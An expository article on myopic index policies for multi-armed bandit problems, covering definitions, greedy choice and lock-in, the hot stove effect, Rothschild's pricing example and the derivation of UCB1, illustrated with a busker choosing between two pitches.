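# Myopic index policies: learners that keep a value for each option and choose the highest

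## Bandit problems and the definition of an index policy

A myopic index policy is a rule for choosing repeatedly among the same options when their values are unknown. The learner keeps a number for each option, updates that number after trying the option, and always chooses the option with the highest current number. Such rules come from the study of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different, unknown payout rates. A doctor dividing patients between two treatments in a trial faces the same problem, as does a website deciding which advertisement to show. According to Kaufmann (2016) in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, Thompson proposed the first strategy for the problem in 1933, and Gittins introduced the first index policy in 1979.

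### Choosing with partial feedback

Suppose a busker can play each day at one of two pitches, the Bridge or the Market. Each pitch is called an arm, each day a round, and the day's tips the reward. Tips vary from day to day around a fixed mean, say €12 at the Bridge and €10 at the Market, but the busker doesn't know either mean. After a day at the Bridge, she knows what she earned there but not what she would have earned at the Market. An investor who follows share prices, by contrast, also sees the prices of the shares she did not buy.

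In general there are $K$ arms, and arm $a$ gives rewards drawn independently from a fixed distribution with mean $\mu_a$. In round $t$ the learner chooses an arm $A_t$ and sees only that arm's reward. The choice can depend only on earlier choices and rewards, so Lattimore and Szepesvári, in the textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, define a policy as any mapping from histories to actions. Index policies are a small subset of these mappings.

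The problem is difficult because the busker must choose each day between earning from the pitch that looks best and learning more about another. Suppose she has tried each pitch once and earned €8 at the Bridge and €11 at the Market. Returning to the Market exploits what she knows. She could instead explore by returning to the Bridge, since one poor day is weak evidence and another visit might show that the Bridge is the better pitch. But if the Market really is better, she loses tips by exploring. The value of what she learns depends on how many days are left to use it, and on the last day of the season it is zero.

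Researchers usually score a policy by its regret, the expected reward lost over $T$ rounds by not always choosing the arm with the highest mean. Writing $\mu^*$ for that highest mean and $N_a(T)$ for the number of rounds in which the learner chose arm $a$,

$$R(T) \;=\; T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{A_t}\Big] \;=\; \sum_{a}(\mu^*-\mu_a)\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)].$$

The right-hand form is the easier one to think with. Regret counts the wrong choices and weights each by the size of the mistake. A busker who can expect to spend 30 of 100 days at the Market has a regret of 30 × €2 = €60. A rainy day at the Bridge adds nothing to it, because the formula uses the arms' means and ignores luck. (There is also a Bayesian version, which averages this quantity over a prior distribution on the means.)

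If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner keeps choosing inferior arms at a steady rate however long it plays. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any policy that does well across a whole family of problems must try each inferior arm a number of times that grows at least like $\log T$, which sets a lower bound on its regret. The closer an inferior arm's reward distribution is to the best arm's, the more often the policy must try it.

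### The working definition

An index policy assigns each arm a number, called its index. The learner computes the index from that arm's own history, which consists of the rounds in which the learner chose the arm and the rewards the arm gave. In each round, the learner picks the arm with the largest current index, without working out how that choice will affect later choices.

No single paper sets the meaning of "myopic index policy". An index policy chooses the arm with the highest index, so only the order of the indices matters, not their size. Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst (2012) observed this in *Meta-Learning of Exploration/Exploitation Strategies*, where they used a computer to search for good index formulas. Because their rewards were never negative, the average reward, twice the average, its square and its square root all put the arms in the same order and so produced the same behaviour.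 Grouping formulas by behaviour typically made the search ten to a hundred times smaller. An index therefore need not be an estimate of anything, although in practice it usually starts from one.

"Myopic" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) uses it for customers who each make a single purchase and have no reason to experiment for the benefit of later customers. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) uses it for a learner that looks exactly one step ahead, estimating the value of one more observation before it has to decide. This learner generally does not follow an index policy, because the value of an observation about one option depends on how good the other options look. In the working definition, "myopic" describes only the final step of choosing the option with the highest value. The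 value itself may take future rewards into account, as it does with the Gittins index, which is the right index for a patient learner who discounts future rewards at a constant rate.

### Six days on two pitches

The simplest index is the arm's average reward so far. The table below shows the busker using it for six days, after trying each pitch once. Each row lists what she has stored that morning (days played, total tips, average), where she goes, and what she earns.

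| Day | Bridge: days, total, average | Market: days, total, average | Goes to | Tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing yet | nothing yet | Bridge (first try) | €14 |
| 2 | 1, €14, **14** | nothing yet | Market (first try) | €10 |
| 3 | 1, €14, **14** | 1, €10, **10** | Bridge | €9 |
| 4 | 2, €23, **11.5** | 1, €10, **10** | Bridge | €4 |
| 5 | 3, €27, **9** | 1, €10, **10** | Market | €13 |
| 6 | 3, €27, **9** | 2, €23, **11.5** | Market | €7 |

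On the seventh morning the Market stands at 30/3 = 10 and the Bridge still at 9, so she returns to the Market.

She stores four figures, two for each pitch, and would still need only four after six hundred days. From the third day on, she compares the two averages each morning. After each day she updates only the row for the pitch she played, so the Market's 10 does not change from the end of day 2 until she goes back on day 5.

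By the regret formula, her three Market days cost €2 each, €6 in all, even though she earned €30 on those days and only €27 at the Bridge. Strictly, regret is the average of this figure over many such seasons. The Bridge is the better pitch, but two poor days have left it with a stored average of €9 against a true mean of €12. Under this rule, that average will not change until the Market's average falls below it.

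### How much may the number depend on?

In published definitions, an index policy assigns each arm a number and chooses the arm with the largest. The definitions differ on what the learner may use to compute that number.

*Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) uses a strict definition. It studies people who play the same game many times against strangers and experiment to find out how the strangers behave, so each strategy is in effect an arm. For each strategy $s$, the subhistory $y_s$ contains the periods in which the player used $s$. A learning rule is an index policy if each strategy has a function $\iota_s$ that turns its subhistory into a real number, and the player always uses a strategy with the largest $\iota_s(y_s)$, breaking ties by a fixed order. The functions can differ between strategies, so a player can start out with a good opinion of one of them. The index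 does not depend on the round number, so a strategy's index stays the same until the player uses that strategy again.

This strictness suits their setting, because they consider only games in which using one strategy reveals nothing about the payoffs of another, and only players whose prior beliefs reflect this. If the busker knew that a festival fills both pitches at once, she could learn something about the Market from a good day at the Bridge, but a rule that values each pitch only by its own history would not use that information.

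Most of the engineering literature also lets the index depend on the round number $t$. Maes and colleagues write the index as a function of the arm's sub-history and "possibly" of $t$. The standard example is the family of upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, which add to an arm's average reward a bonus that is larger the less the learner has tried the arm. In UCB1, the best-known of these rules, the bonus also grows slowly with $t$. Apart from the round number, the formulas that Maes and colleagues collected use an arm's average reward, the standard deviation of its rewards and the number of times the learner has played it. Earlier, Agrawal (1995), in *Sample mean based index policies with O(log n) regret*, built policies that use an arm's rewards only through their average and still hold regret to logarithmic growth.

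Authors do not always mention that an index may depend on the round number, $t$. Kaufmann describes index policies as computing each index from the rewards "observed from this arm only", but then analyses two rules, kl-UCB and Bayes-UCB, whose formulas both contain $t$. Lattimore and Szepesvári write that an index "usually" depends only on the current time step and the samples from that arm. Versions of the same algorithm can also differ in whether they use the round number. In Bayes-UCB the learner holds a probability distribution over each arm's mean and takes a high percentile of it as the index. In Kaufmann's version the percentile is the same for every arm and rises with the round number. With the simplest setting of the rule's one free parameter, it is the 99th in round 100 and the 99.9th in round 1,000. Fudenberg and He use a variant in which the percentile depends on how often the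 learner has played that particular arm, so the rule meets their strict definition. The first UCB rule in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook also meets it, because they fix the confidence level before play begins and the bonus therefore changes only when the learner plays the arm.

Banihashem and colleagues go furthest. Their customers arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews of two products, buy one and leave a review of their own. For a product with $n$ reviews and average score $\hat\mu$ (on a scale from 0 to 1), a customer's index may be any number in the interval

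$$\Big[\hat\mu-\sqrt{\eta/n}\,,\;\; \hat\mu+\sqrt{\eta/n}\Big],$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\eta$ is a constant describing the population. With $\eta = 1$ and 25 reviews averaging 0.6, anything from 0.4 to 0.8 will do. With 100 reviews the range narrows to 0.5–0.7. Where in the interval a customer lands is entirely up to her. She may be an optimist or a pessimist, give recent reviews more weight, or pick a point at random. She may even think better of one product because the other has good reviews, which breaks the own-history condition outright. Banihashem and colleagues want this latitude because they are proving that such populations can fail to find the better product, and the proof is worth more if it covers every customer whose opinion is roughly in line with the evidence.

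These three definitions are not nested. Fudenberg and He restrict the inputs to the index but not its value. Their definition therefore includes a player who gives one strategy a constant index of 1 and all the others 0, and so learns nothing, as well as a player who always picks the strategy with the worst average. Banihashem and colleagues leave the inputs free but tie the index's value to the average, which excludes both of those players. If $\eta$ is held constant, their definition also excludes UCB1, because its bonus eventually outgrows any fixed interval.

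### What follows from the strict version

Suppose each arm's index depends only on that arm's own history. An arm's history grows only when the learner chooses that arm, so its index stays the same in every round when the learner chooses a different one.

So only the chosen arm's index can change in any round. The other indices stay fixed, and the highest of them, the runner-up's, serves as a threshold. The learner keeps choosing the same arm while that arm's index is above the threshold and switches to the runner-up when it falls below. If the two indices are equal, the tie-breaking rule decides. An observer who knows the indices can therefore predict which arm the learner would switch to and how far the current arm's index must fall first. In the busker's case, the threshold was 10 on days 3 and 4, and the Bridge's average fell from 14 to 11.5 to 9.

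An arm's index can fall even after a good reward. Suppose the busker adds to each pitch's average a bonus of €4 divided by the number of days she has played there. A pitch that paid €10 on its only day has an index of €14. If it pays €11 the next day, its average rises to €10.50 but its bonus shrinks to €2, so its index drops to €12.50 and another pitch may now rank higher.

Freezing also leaves a mark on the data. When an arm has a bad run the learner walks away, and the low average stays on the books. After a good run the learner keeps playing, and further rewards pull the flattering average back towards the truth. Low errors last longer than high ones. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the exact size of the effect. With $\hat\mu_a$ for the arm's average and $N_a$ for the number of times the learner has played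 it,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_a]-\mu_a \;=\; -\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_a,\,N_a)}{\mathbb{E}[N_a]}.$$

If a high average goes together with many plays, the covariance is positive and the average tends to underestimate the arm's true value. The busker's estimate of 9 for a €12 pitch is a typical error of this kind. The bias is reliably downward only if the arm and the stopping date are fixed beforehand. Shin and colleagues show that stopping the experiment when an arm looks good, or reporting whichever arm came out on top, pushes the bias upward and can produce a net overestimate.

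The last consequence is that whether arm $a$ ranks above arm $b$ depends only on the histories of $a$ and $b$. A third arm $c$ with a strong record may lead the learner to choose neither $a$ nor $b$, but it cannot change which of those two the learner would pick if $c$ were removed. Shin and colleagues cite a similar condition, "Independence of Irrelevant Options", from earlier work by Nie and others on the same bias.

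Sensible learners can violate this. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the decision-maker gathers information first and then makes a single choice. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and option 3 has a known value. Finding out the true value of option 1 or of option 2 subtracts 0.2 from the payoff each time. The problem is which of the two to look at first.

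Which option to look at first depends on the value of option 3. If option 3 is worth 0, looking first at option 1 and acting optimally from there yields 1.05 on average, against 1.0125 for starting with option 2. If option 3 is worth 1, the averages are 1.1375 and 1.2, so starting with option 2 is better. When option 3 is worth 0, the decision-maker will take option 2 anyway unless option 1 turns out well, so it is more useful to check option 1. When option 3 is worth 1, finding out that option 2 is bad becomes useful because the decision-maker can take option 3 instead. No index policy can reproduce this reversal, so a similar reversal in a learner's behaviour is evidence that no index describes that learner.

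### What survives when the round number comes in

If the formula includes $t$, an arm's index can change even when the arm isn't played. For example, the busker could use a crude index equal to a pitch's average plus the day number divided by the days she has played there. (UCB1's bonus also grows while an arm is idle, but far more slowly.) On day 3 the Bridge has an index of 14 + 3 = 17 and the Market 10 + 3 = 13, so she plays the Bridge and earns €9, as before. On day 4 the Bridge has 11.5 + 4/2 = 13.5 and the Market 10 + 4/1 = 14, so she switches to the Market, a day earlier than under the plain average. The Market's index rose from 13 to 14 without a visit, and without that rise the Bridge would still have had the higher index.

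An idle arm's index therefore no longer stays fixed, and neither does the threshold below which the current arm's index must fall before the learner switches. With three or more arms, the next arm chosen may not be the previous runner-up, because the index of a rarely tried arm rises faster than that of a well-known one. An idle arm's index still depends only on its own history and the current time, so an observer can compute it in advance, and rewards from other arms cannot change it.

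The third-arm property still holds within a round, because both indices use the same $t$ and neither depends on the third arm's rewards. Across rounds it can fail. Suppose that by the morning of day 7 the busker has averaged €12 over four days at the Bridge and €10 over two at the Market. Her crude rule gives 12 + 7/4 = 13.75 for the Bridge and 10 + 7/2 = 13.5 for the Market, so it favours the Bridge. Now a third pitch opens at the Station, pays €30 a day, keeps her busy on days 7 and 8, and shuts. On day 9 the indices are 14.25 for the Bridge and 14.5 for the Market, so she goes to the Market, though nothing has happened at either pitch since day 7. The order reversed because two days passed while she was at the Station, regardless of what it paid. Under the strict definition she would have gone back to the Bridge.

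In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, two customers who read the same reviews may give a product different indices, so its index can change even without new reviews. The range of permitted indices, however, depends on the product's average review and review count, so it stays the same while nobody buys the product. When one product's whole range lies above the other's, every customer must buy the first. When the ranges overlap, the definition allows either choice.

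## Choosing the option with the highest average

In the six-day table, the busker went each morning to the pitch with the higher average, adding nothing to the average of a pitch she had hardly tried. This is called the greedy rule.

### Updating the average

Write $Q_n$ for an arm's average after $n$ plays and $r_n$ for its $n$th reward. Then

$$Q_n = Q_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(r_n - Q_{n-1}).$$

Before day 4, the Bridge had an average of €11.50 over two days. On day 4 it paid €4, which was €7.50 less. Because this was its third payment, the average fell by a third of that difference, €2.50, to €9.

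The step $1/n$ shrinks as experience builds up. After 1,000 days averaging €12, a day that pays €2 lowers the average by about a cent. That is sensible if the pitch never changes, but if half its foot traffic moves to another street, the busker will take years to notice. Many models of learning therefore replace $1/n$ with a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the learning rate. Writing the update out in full from a starting value $Q_0$ gives

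$$Q_n = (1-\alpha)^n Q_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\,r_i .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the latest reward has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the reward from ten plays earlier about 0.035. The same €2 day now lowers the busker's estimate by €1. Her estimate follows changes in a pitch's average takings, but it keeps fluctuating even when that average stays the same.

This recency-weighted average uses only the arm's own history, so it is still an index under the strict definition. Recency is measured in plays of that arm, so if the busker last visited the Market six months ago, that day's tips have the same weight today as they did the next morning.

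### Starting values

Under the plain average, an arm's first reward completely replaces its starting value, so the starting value affects only whether the arm gets a first try. For example, suppose the busker begins with both estimates at zero and earns €14 on her first day at the Bridge. Tips are never negative, so the Bridge's average stays above zero and she never visits the Market.

High starting values have the opposite effect. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* recommends them to make a greedy learner try many arms early on. Suppose the busker expects €30 from each pitch and learns at a rate of 0.1. Each visit disappoints her, so she lowers her estimate for that pitch and the other looks better. If each pitch always paid its mean, she would make 22 visits to the Market before its estimate fell below the Bridge's mean of €12, and then she would never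 go back. Her regret from those visits would total €44.

The exploration lasts only as long as the false optimism. If the Market improves the following year, her estimates will give her no reason to go there and find out.

### A two-in-three chance of dropping the better arm

Suppose a learner has two arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner is given this value in advance. The risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so on average it gives 0.1 more per round. The learner uses the plain average as its index, tries the risky arm first and chooses it whenever the two indices are equal.

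Let $D$ be the number of successes on the risky arm minus the number of failures. The arm's average is at least 0.5 exactly when $D \ge 0$, so the learner stays until $D$ first reaches −1 and then moves to the safe arm. The risky arm's average then stays below 0.5 because the learner no longer tries it, and the safe arm always yields exactly 0.5, so the learner never returns. This is lock-in, in which the learner permanently stops choosing the best arm.

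How likely is it? $D$ is a random walk that goes up by 1 with probability 0.6 and down by 1 with probability 0.4. Let $q$ be the probability that it ever falls one step below where it started. With probability 0.4 this happens on the first play. Otherwise $D$ rises to 1 and has to fall two steps, each with probability $q$. So

$$q = 0.4 + 0.6\,q^2 ,$$

which has the solutions $q = 1$ and $q = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3$. The first is impossible. If $D$ were certain to fall one step from wherever it stood, it would be certain to fall below every number, whereas in fact it rises by 0.2 per play on average and in the long run climbs without limit. The learner therefore abandons the better arm with probability 2/3.

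To find how long this takes, keep only the runs that end in abandonment and let $m$ be their average length. Of these runs, a share of $0.4/(2/3) = 0.6$ begin with a failure and end there. The remaining 0.4 begin with a success and then have to fall two steps, which takes $2m$ further plays on average. Hence

$$m = 1 + 0.4\times 2m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 5 .$$

Six in ten of the abandonments happen on the very first play, and a few long runs pull the average up to five.

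Each round on the safe arm adds 0.1 to the regret, so the expected regret over 1,000 rounds is about 2/3 × 995 × 0.1, or 66. A learner who never tried the risky arm would have a regret of 100. By the same algebra, for any success probability $p$ above one half, the learner abandons the risky arm with probability $(1-p)/p$ and, when it does, has played that arm $1/(2p-1)$ times on average.

| Risky arm succeeds with probability | Chance of lock-in | Average plays before leaving | Expected long-run loss per round |
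|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 96% | 50 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 5 | 0.067 |
| 0.7 | 43% | 2.5 | 0.086 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 1.25 | 0.044 |

Lock-in is most likely when the arms are nearly equal, and choosing the worse one then loses little. The expected loss is largest when the difference between the arms is moderate, at a success probability of about 0.71.

A constant learning rate makes lock-in certain. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting value no higher than 1, the risky arm's estimate never exceeds 1. Seven failures in a row multiply the estimate by $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, which always takes it below 0.5. Such a run will eventually occur, so this learner is bound to drop the better arm, even after ten thousand good rounds.

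A greedy learner can also fail without a safe arm. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, recall a classic case in which every arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 and the learner begins with one sample of each. If the best arm gives a 0 and another arm gives a 1, the greedy learner never tries the best arm again, because the best arm's average stays at 0 and the other arm's average always stays above 0. A larger starting sample makes this particular failure very rare, but Banihashem and colleagues proved that greedy learners fail much more generally.

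### Errors that correct themselves and errors that don't

Now suppose the risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.4, making it the worse arm by 0.1. The walk drifts downwards, and the learner is certain to leave the arm, after five plays on average. A learner that overrates a bad arm therefore loses about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in total, however long the game lasts, while one that underrates a good arm loses 0.1 in every remaining round.

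The costs differ because, as with the busker's pitches, further play corrects only the overestimates.

Underestimates can outlast overestimates even if the learner never abandons an arm. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who samples less after a bad start but does not stop. The payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all the learner's samples is then −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end with a negative average.

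The final average depends on how much new data dilutes the first impression. Suppose an option's true mean is zero. If the first two payoffs average +1 and the learner takes ten more draws, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1 and the learner takes only one more, it is −2/3. Denrell proved that the expected final average is below the true mean for any payoff distribution, provided the size of the second sample strictly increases with the average of the first. The same holds for a learner with a constant learning rate and a correct starting belief.

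Unlike a learner who ignores sample size, a Bayesian learner who starts from a correct prior and weights each piece of evidence correctly does not underestimate options on average. But if the prior and the payoffs are both normal, more than half of Bayesian learners still end up with a belief below the prior mean, and a minority with high beliefs balance them out. The typical opinion of an option in any one group can therefore be too low even if everyone has reasoned correctly.

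### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and will not jump on one again. The problem is that the cat will not jump on a cold stove either, as Fujikawa points out in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*.

Denrell and March argued that repeating whatever has worked is enough to make people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change, tendencies usually explained by character or culture. Their reason was that this habit works against any option that may look worse at first than it is. Risky options often look worse than they are because their early results vary so much, and new options often do too.

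A small change to the example makes the point about risk. Let the risky arm pay 1 with probability 0.5, so that both arms are worth 0.5 on average and a learner who cares only about averages should have no preference. The equation for $q$ becomes $q = 0.5 + 0.5q^2$, and its only solution is 1. Every learner ends up on the safe arm, and about 92% are there after 100 rounds, even though ties go to the risky arm. Anyone watching would call these learners risk-averse, but nothing in their rule refers to risk. (A learner whose index penalises variance would make similar choices for a different reason.)

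Denrell developed the general theory in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007). A risk-neutral decision-maker can learn to prefer a sure thing to an uncertain option with the same mean and a symmetric distribution, even when following an optimal learning policy. With a negatively skewed option, one that usually pays a little more than its mean and occasionally far less, the decision-maker can become risk seeking instead. Suppose an arm pays 0.6 nine times in ten and −0.4 otherwise, which again averages 0.5. After five plays, 59% of greedy learners have not yet seen a loss and still choose it over the safe arm, compared with 31% who still choose the symmetric arm.

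His model also implies that people take more risks when they learn what the option they passed up would have paid. This prediction is a useful test of the explanation, because seeing those results would let a learner correct an underestimate without choosing the option again, but would not remove a real dislike of risk.

Denrell and March found that the effect is weaker, and learners take up risky and new activities more readily, when they adapt slowly or imprecisely or remember past results less reliably. But these learners also persist longer with options that really are poor. For example, suppose the learner starts by crediting the risky arm with ten imaginary successes. $D$ now has to fall eleven steps instead of one, so the chance of abandoning the 0.6 arm drops from 67% to $(2/3)^{11}$, or about 1%. But if the arm succeeds only 40% of the time, the learner needs 55 plays on average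 to give it up, instead of five.

### Rothschild's seller

Planning ahead does not always prevent lock-in, as the economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974. He studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price, chooses from a finite set of prices, and maximises revenue over an endless future in which later money counts for less. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually, and found that in general the seller is not.

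Suppose the two arms from before are prices a seller can charge. Every customer buys at 50 cents, while six in ten buy at €1, bringing in an average of 60 cents per customer. The seller knows that either six in ten or four in ten customers will pay €1, and at the start she considers both equally likely. She values revenue from each customer at 90% of revenue from the one before. Let $\pi$ be her current probability that the figure is six in ten.

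Offering €1 to the next customer brings in $40 + 20\pi$ cents on average, against a sure 50. What she might gain in return is the knowledge that €1 is the better price, which is worth at most 10 cents on each later customer, or 90 cents in all after discounting. So another trial cannot be worthwhile once

$$10 - 20\pi \;>\; 90\pi, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \pi < \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

The seller must give up on €1 by the time refusals outnumber sales by six, when $\pi$ has fallen to about 0.08. At 50 cents everyone buys, so she learns nothing more and never goes back. If six in ten customers really would pay €1, the chance that refusals ever outnumber sales by six is $(2/3)^6$, or almost 9%, so at least that share of optimal sellers settle on the wrong price forever. A greedy seller with the same beliefs does so 67% of the time. Greater patience lowers the optimal seller's risk, but it stays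 above zero as long as she discounts the future at all.

Harrison and colleagues describe another way learning can stop, in which a seller can charge any price in a range. In one of their examples, the probability of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. Both formulas give one half at a price of 1, so a sale or a refusal at that price doesn't help show which is true. A myopic seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 will charge 1, because she expects to sell with probability $1 - 0.5p$ and her expected revenue, $p(1-0.5p)$, is highest there. Her belief then never changes, so she keeps charging 1, although the best price is about 0.78 if the first formula is true and 1.33 if the second is.

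This seller does not follow an own-history index, since a sale at one price changes her opinion of all the others. Sharing information between options did not prevent her from failing, however. Harrison and colleagues fixed the problem with two modified versions of the myopic policy, each of which keeps the total expected loss below a fixed bound no matter how many customers arrive.

### Where the greedy rule does well

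Rewards from one arm can also show how good another is. *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit* (2022) describes a result of Feldman's in which the player knows both reward distributions but not which arm has which. The myopic choice is then optimal. If we know that one pitch pays €12 on average and the other €10, a poor day at the Bridge makes it more likely that the Market is the €12 pitch.

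*A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis) studies arms whose means all depend on a single unknown number $Z$. Arm $\ell$ has mean $\eta_\ell + u_\ell Z$, where the learner knows $\eta_\ell$ and $u_\ell$. If every $u_\ell$ differs from zero, every play gives information about $Z$, and the greedy learner settles on the best arm with probability one. But with normally distributed rewards, adding one arm with a known payoff ($u_\ell = 0$) can bring lock-in back, because a learner who moves to that arm stops learning about $Z$. The safe arm in the 2/3 example has the same effect.

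Slivkins and colleagues turned these cases into a general condition. Their learner has a finite list of possible reward functions, each giving a mean for every arm. In each round it finds the function that best fits the data and plays that function's best arm. An inferior arm is self-identifiable if knowing its exact mean would rule it out as the best arm. When every inferior arm is self-identifiable, the greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically. Otherwise the list contains a decoy, a false function in which some inferior arm has its true mean but is the best arm. Starting from one sample per arm, the learner then has a positive chance of playing that inferior arm forever.

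Suppose the learner knows that the means of the safe and risky arms add up to 1.1. It can then infer from the safe arm's mean of 0.5 that the risky arm's mean is 0.6, so there is no decoy. If the learner knows only that the risky arm's mean is either 0.6 or 0.3, then 0.3 is a decoy, because the safe arm would then be best and playing it would never rule out 0.3. A learner that judges each arm only by its own history has no such list of possible means to narrow down, and nearly always faces a decoy.

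The proof guarantees only that the greedy learner has some chance of getting stuck, and that chance may be tiny. Success under this condition is also weak evidence in favour of greedy choice. Slivkins and colleagues point out that the problem is then so easy that almost any reasonable algorithm achieves sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. They found that the greedy learner fails on almost every instance of several standard reward structures, including one where an arm's mean is a linear function of its known features.

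Greedy choice is more likely to do well when circumstances vary from round to round. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees relevant information, called the context, before each choice, as a doctor sees a patient's age and test results. If the patients vary enough, different treatments look best for different patients, so the doctor ends up trying all the treatments while always prescribing the one that seems best. Banihashem and colleagues cite several proofs that the greedy rule does well in such settings, but describe the assumptions as very strong. Besides diverse contexts, the proofs need rewards that depend linearly on the context, so that what the doctor learns from one group of patients carries over to another. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy choice again fails on almost all instances if the learner may assume only that similar contexts have similar rewards.

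Having many good arms helps even a learner who judges each arm separately. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) assume that the number of arms is at least the square root of the number of rounds and that the arms' means are drawn at random from a prior. With 10,000 rounds and 100 arms whose means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten arms will have a mean above 0.9. If there were exactly ten, and each independently had an even chance of being wrongly discarded, the learner would lose all ten about once in a thousand times. Lock-in still happens, but another good arm is usually available. The learner also moves on to a different arm when one does poorly, which Bayati and colleagues call free exploration.

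They proved that for rewards of 0 or 1, a greedy learner restricted to a random subset of the arms achieves the best possible rate of regret growth. In their simulations, the greedy rule also beat an upper confidence bound rule restricted to about $\sqrt{T}$ arms, which chose inferior arms too often. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports sublinear worst-case regret for the greedy rule on a subset of arms in several other models, and recommends it as a standard baseline when many arms are close to the best. In its experiments, the rule outperformed the leading alternatives over relatively short horizons, when a learner has little time to benefit from exploring.

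## Adding a bonus for options tried less often

A greedy learner gets stuck because it has no mechanism for returning to an arm it has underrated. One remedy is the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average. But if ε is constant, the learner keeps trying bad arms at the same rate, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

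Upper confidence bound rules instead build exploration into the index, by adding a bonus to the average reward of arms tried less often. The learner still chooses greedily, taking the arm with the highest index. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner values each arm near the top of the range consistent with the evidence so far. If the arm is that good, the learner gets high rewards, and if it isn't, the new rewards lower its index.

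### Deriving UCB1

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the learner has played an arm $n$ times. By a standard result, the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, the average $\hat\mu$ of $n$ independent rewards falls short of the true mean $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability

$$P(\hat\mu \le \mu-\varepsilon)\;\le\; e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to an acceptable probability of error $p$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bonus, $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(1/p)/(2n)}$. The true mean is then below $\hat\mu+\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-p$. That sum is an upper confidence bound, hence the name UCB.

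In UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, the permitted error shrinks as the game goes on. They set $p=t^{-4}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds played so far on all arms together. Then $\ln(1/p)=4\ln t$, and the index of arm $a$ is

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}\,,$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward, $n_a$ is the number of times the learner has played it, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The learner begins by playing every arm once, because the formula has no value at $n_a=0$. Four times as many plays halve the bonus, if $t$ stays the same.

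The error probability is set as low as $t^{-4}$, about one in 400,000 after 25 rounds, because the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound applies to a number of plays fixed in advance, whereas in a bandit problem the number depends on the rewards. Auer and colleagues therefore allowed for every pair of play counts that the best arm and an inferior arm could have by round $t$. There are at most $t^2$ such pairs and two possible errors for each, so the chance of an error in round $t$ is at most $2t^2\times t^{-4}=2/t^2$. Over any number of rounds, these chances add up to at most $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3.

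### A choice between two arms

Suppose that after 25 rounds arm A has averaged 0.6 over 20 plays and arm B has averaged 0.5 over 5. Since $2\ln 25\approx 6.44$, the indices are

$$0.6+\sqrt{6.44/20}\approx 1.17 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5+\sqrt{6.44/5}\approx 1.63 .$$

The learner picks B, even though B has the lower average. Both indices are above 1, the highest mean any arm could have, so they are useless as estimates, but the learner only needs them to rank the arms.

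The table follows the learner on the assumption that B's average stays at 0.5.

| Rounds so far | A: plays, index | B: plays, index | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20, 1.17 | 5, 1.63 | B |
| 30 | 20, 1.18 | 10, 1.32 | B |
| 34 | 20, 1.19 | 14, 1.21 | B |
| 35 | 20, 1.20 | 15, 1.19 | A |

After ten plays of B in a row, the learner returns to A, mostly because B's bonus has shrunk. A's index also rises from 1.17 to 1.20 while the learner isn't playing it. Under the strict definition of an index policy, that index would have stayed at 1.17.

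The bonus rises slowly: if the learner never played A again, A's bonus would grow from 0.57 to 0.83 after 1,000 rounds and to 1.18 after a million. But it has no upper limit, so the index of a neglected arm eventually overtakes any other and the learner must go back to that arm, which makes permanent lock-in impossible under UCB1.

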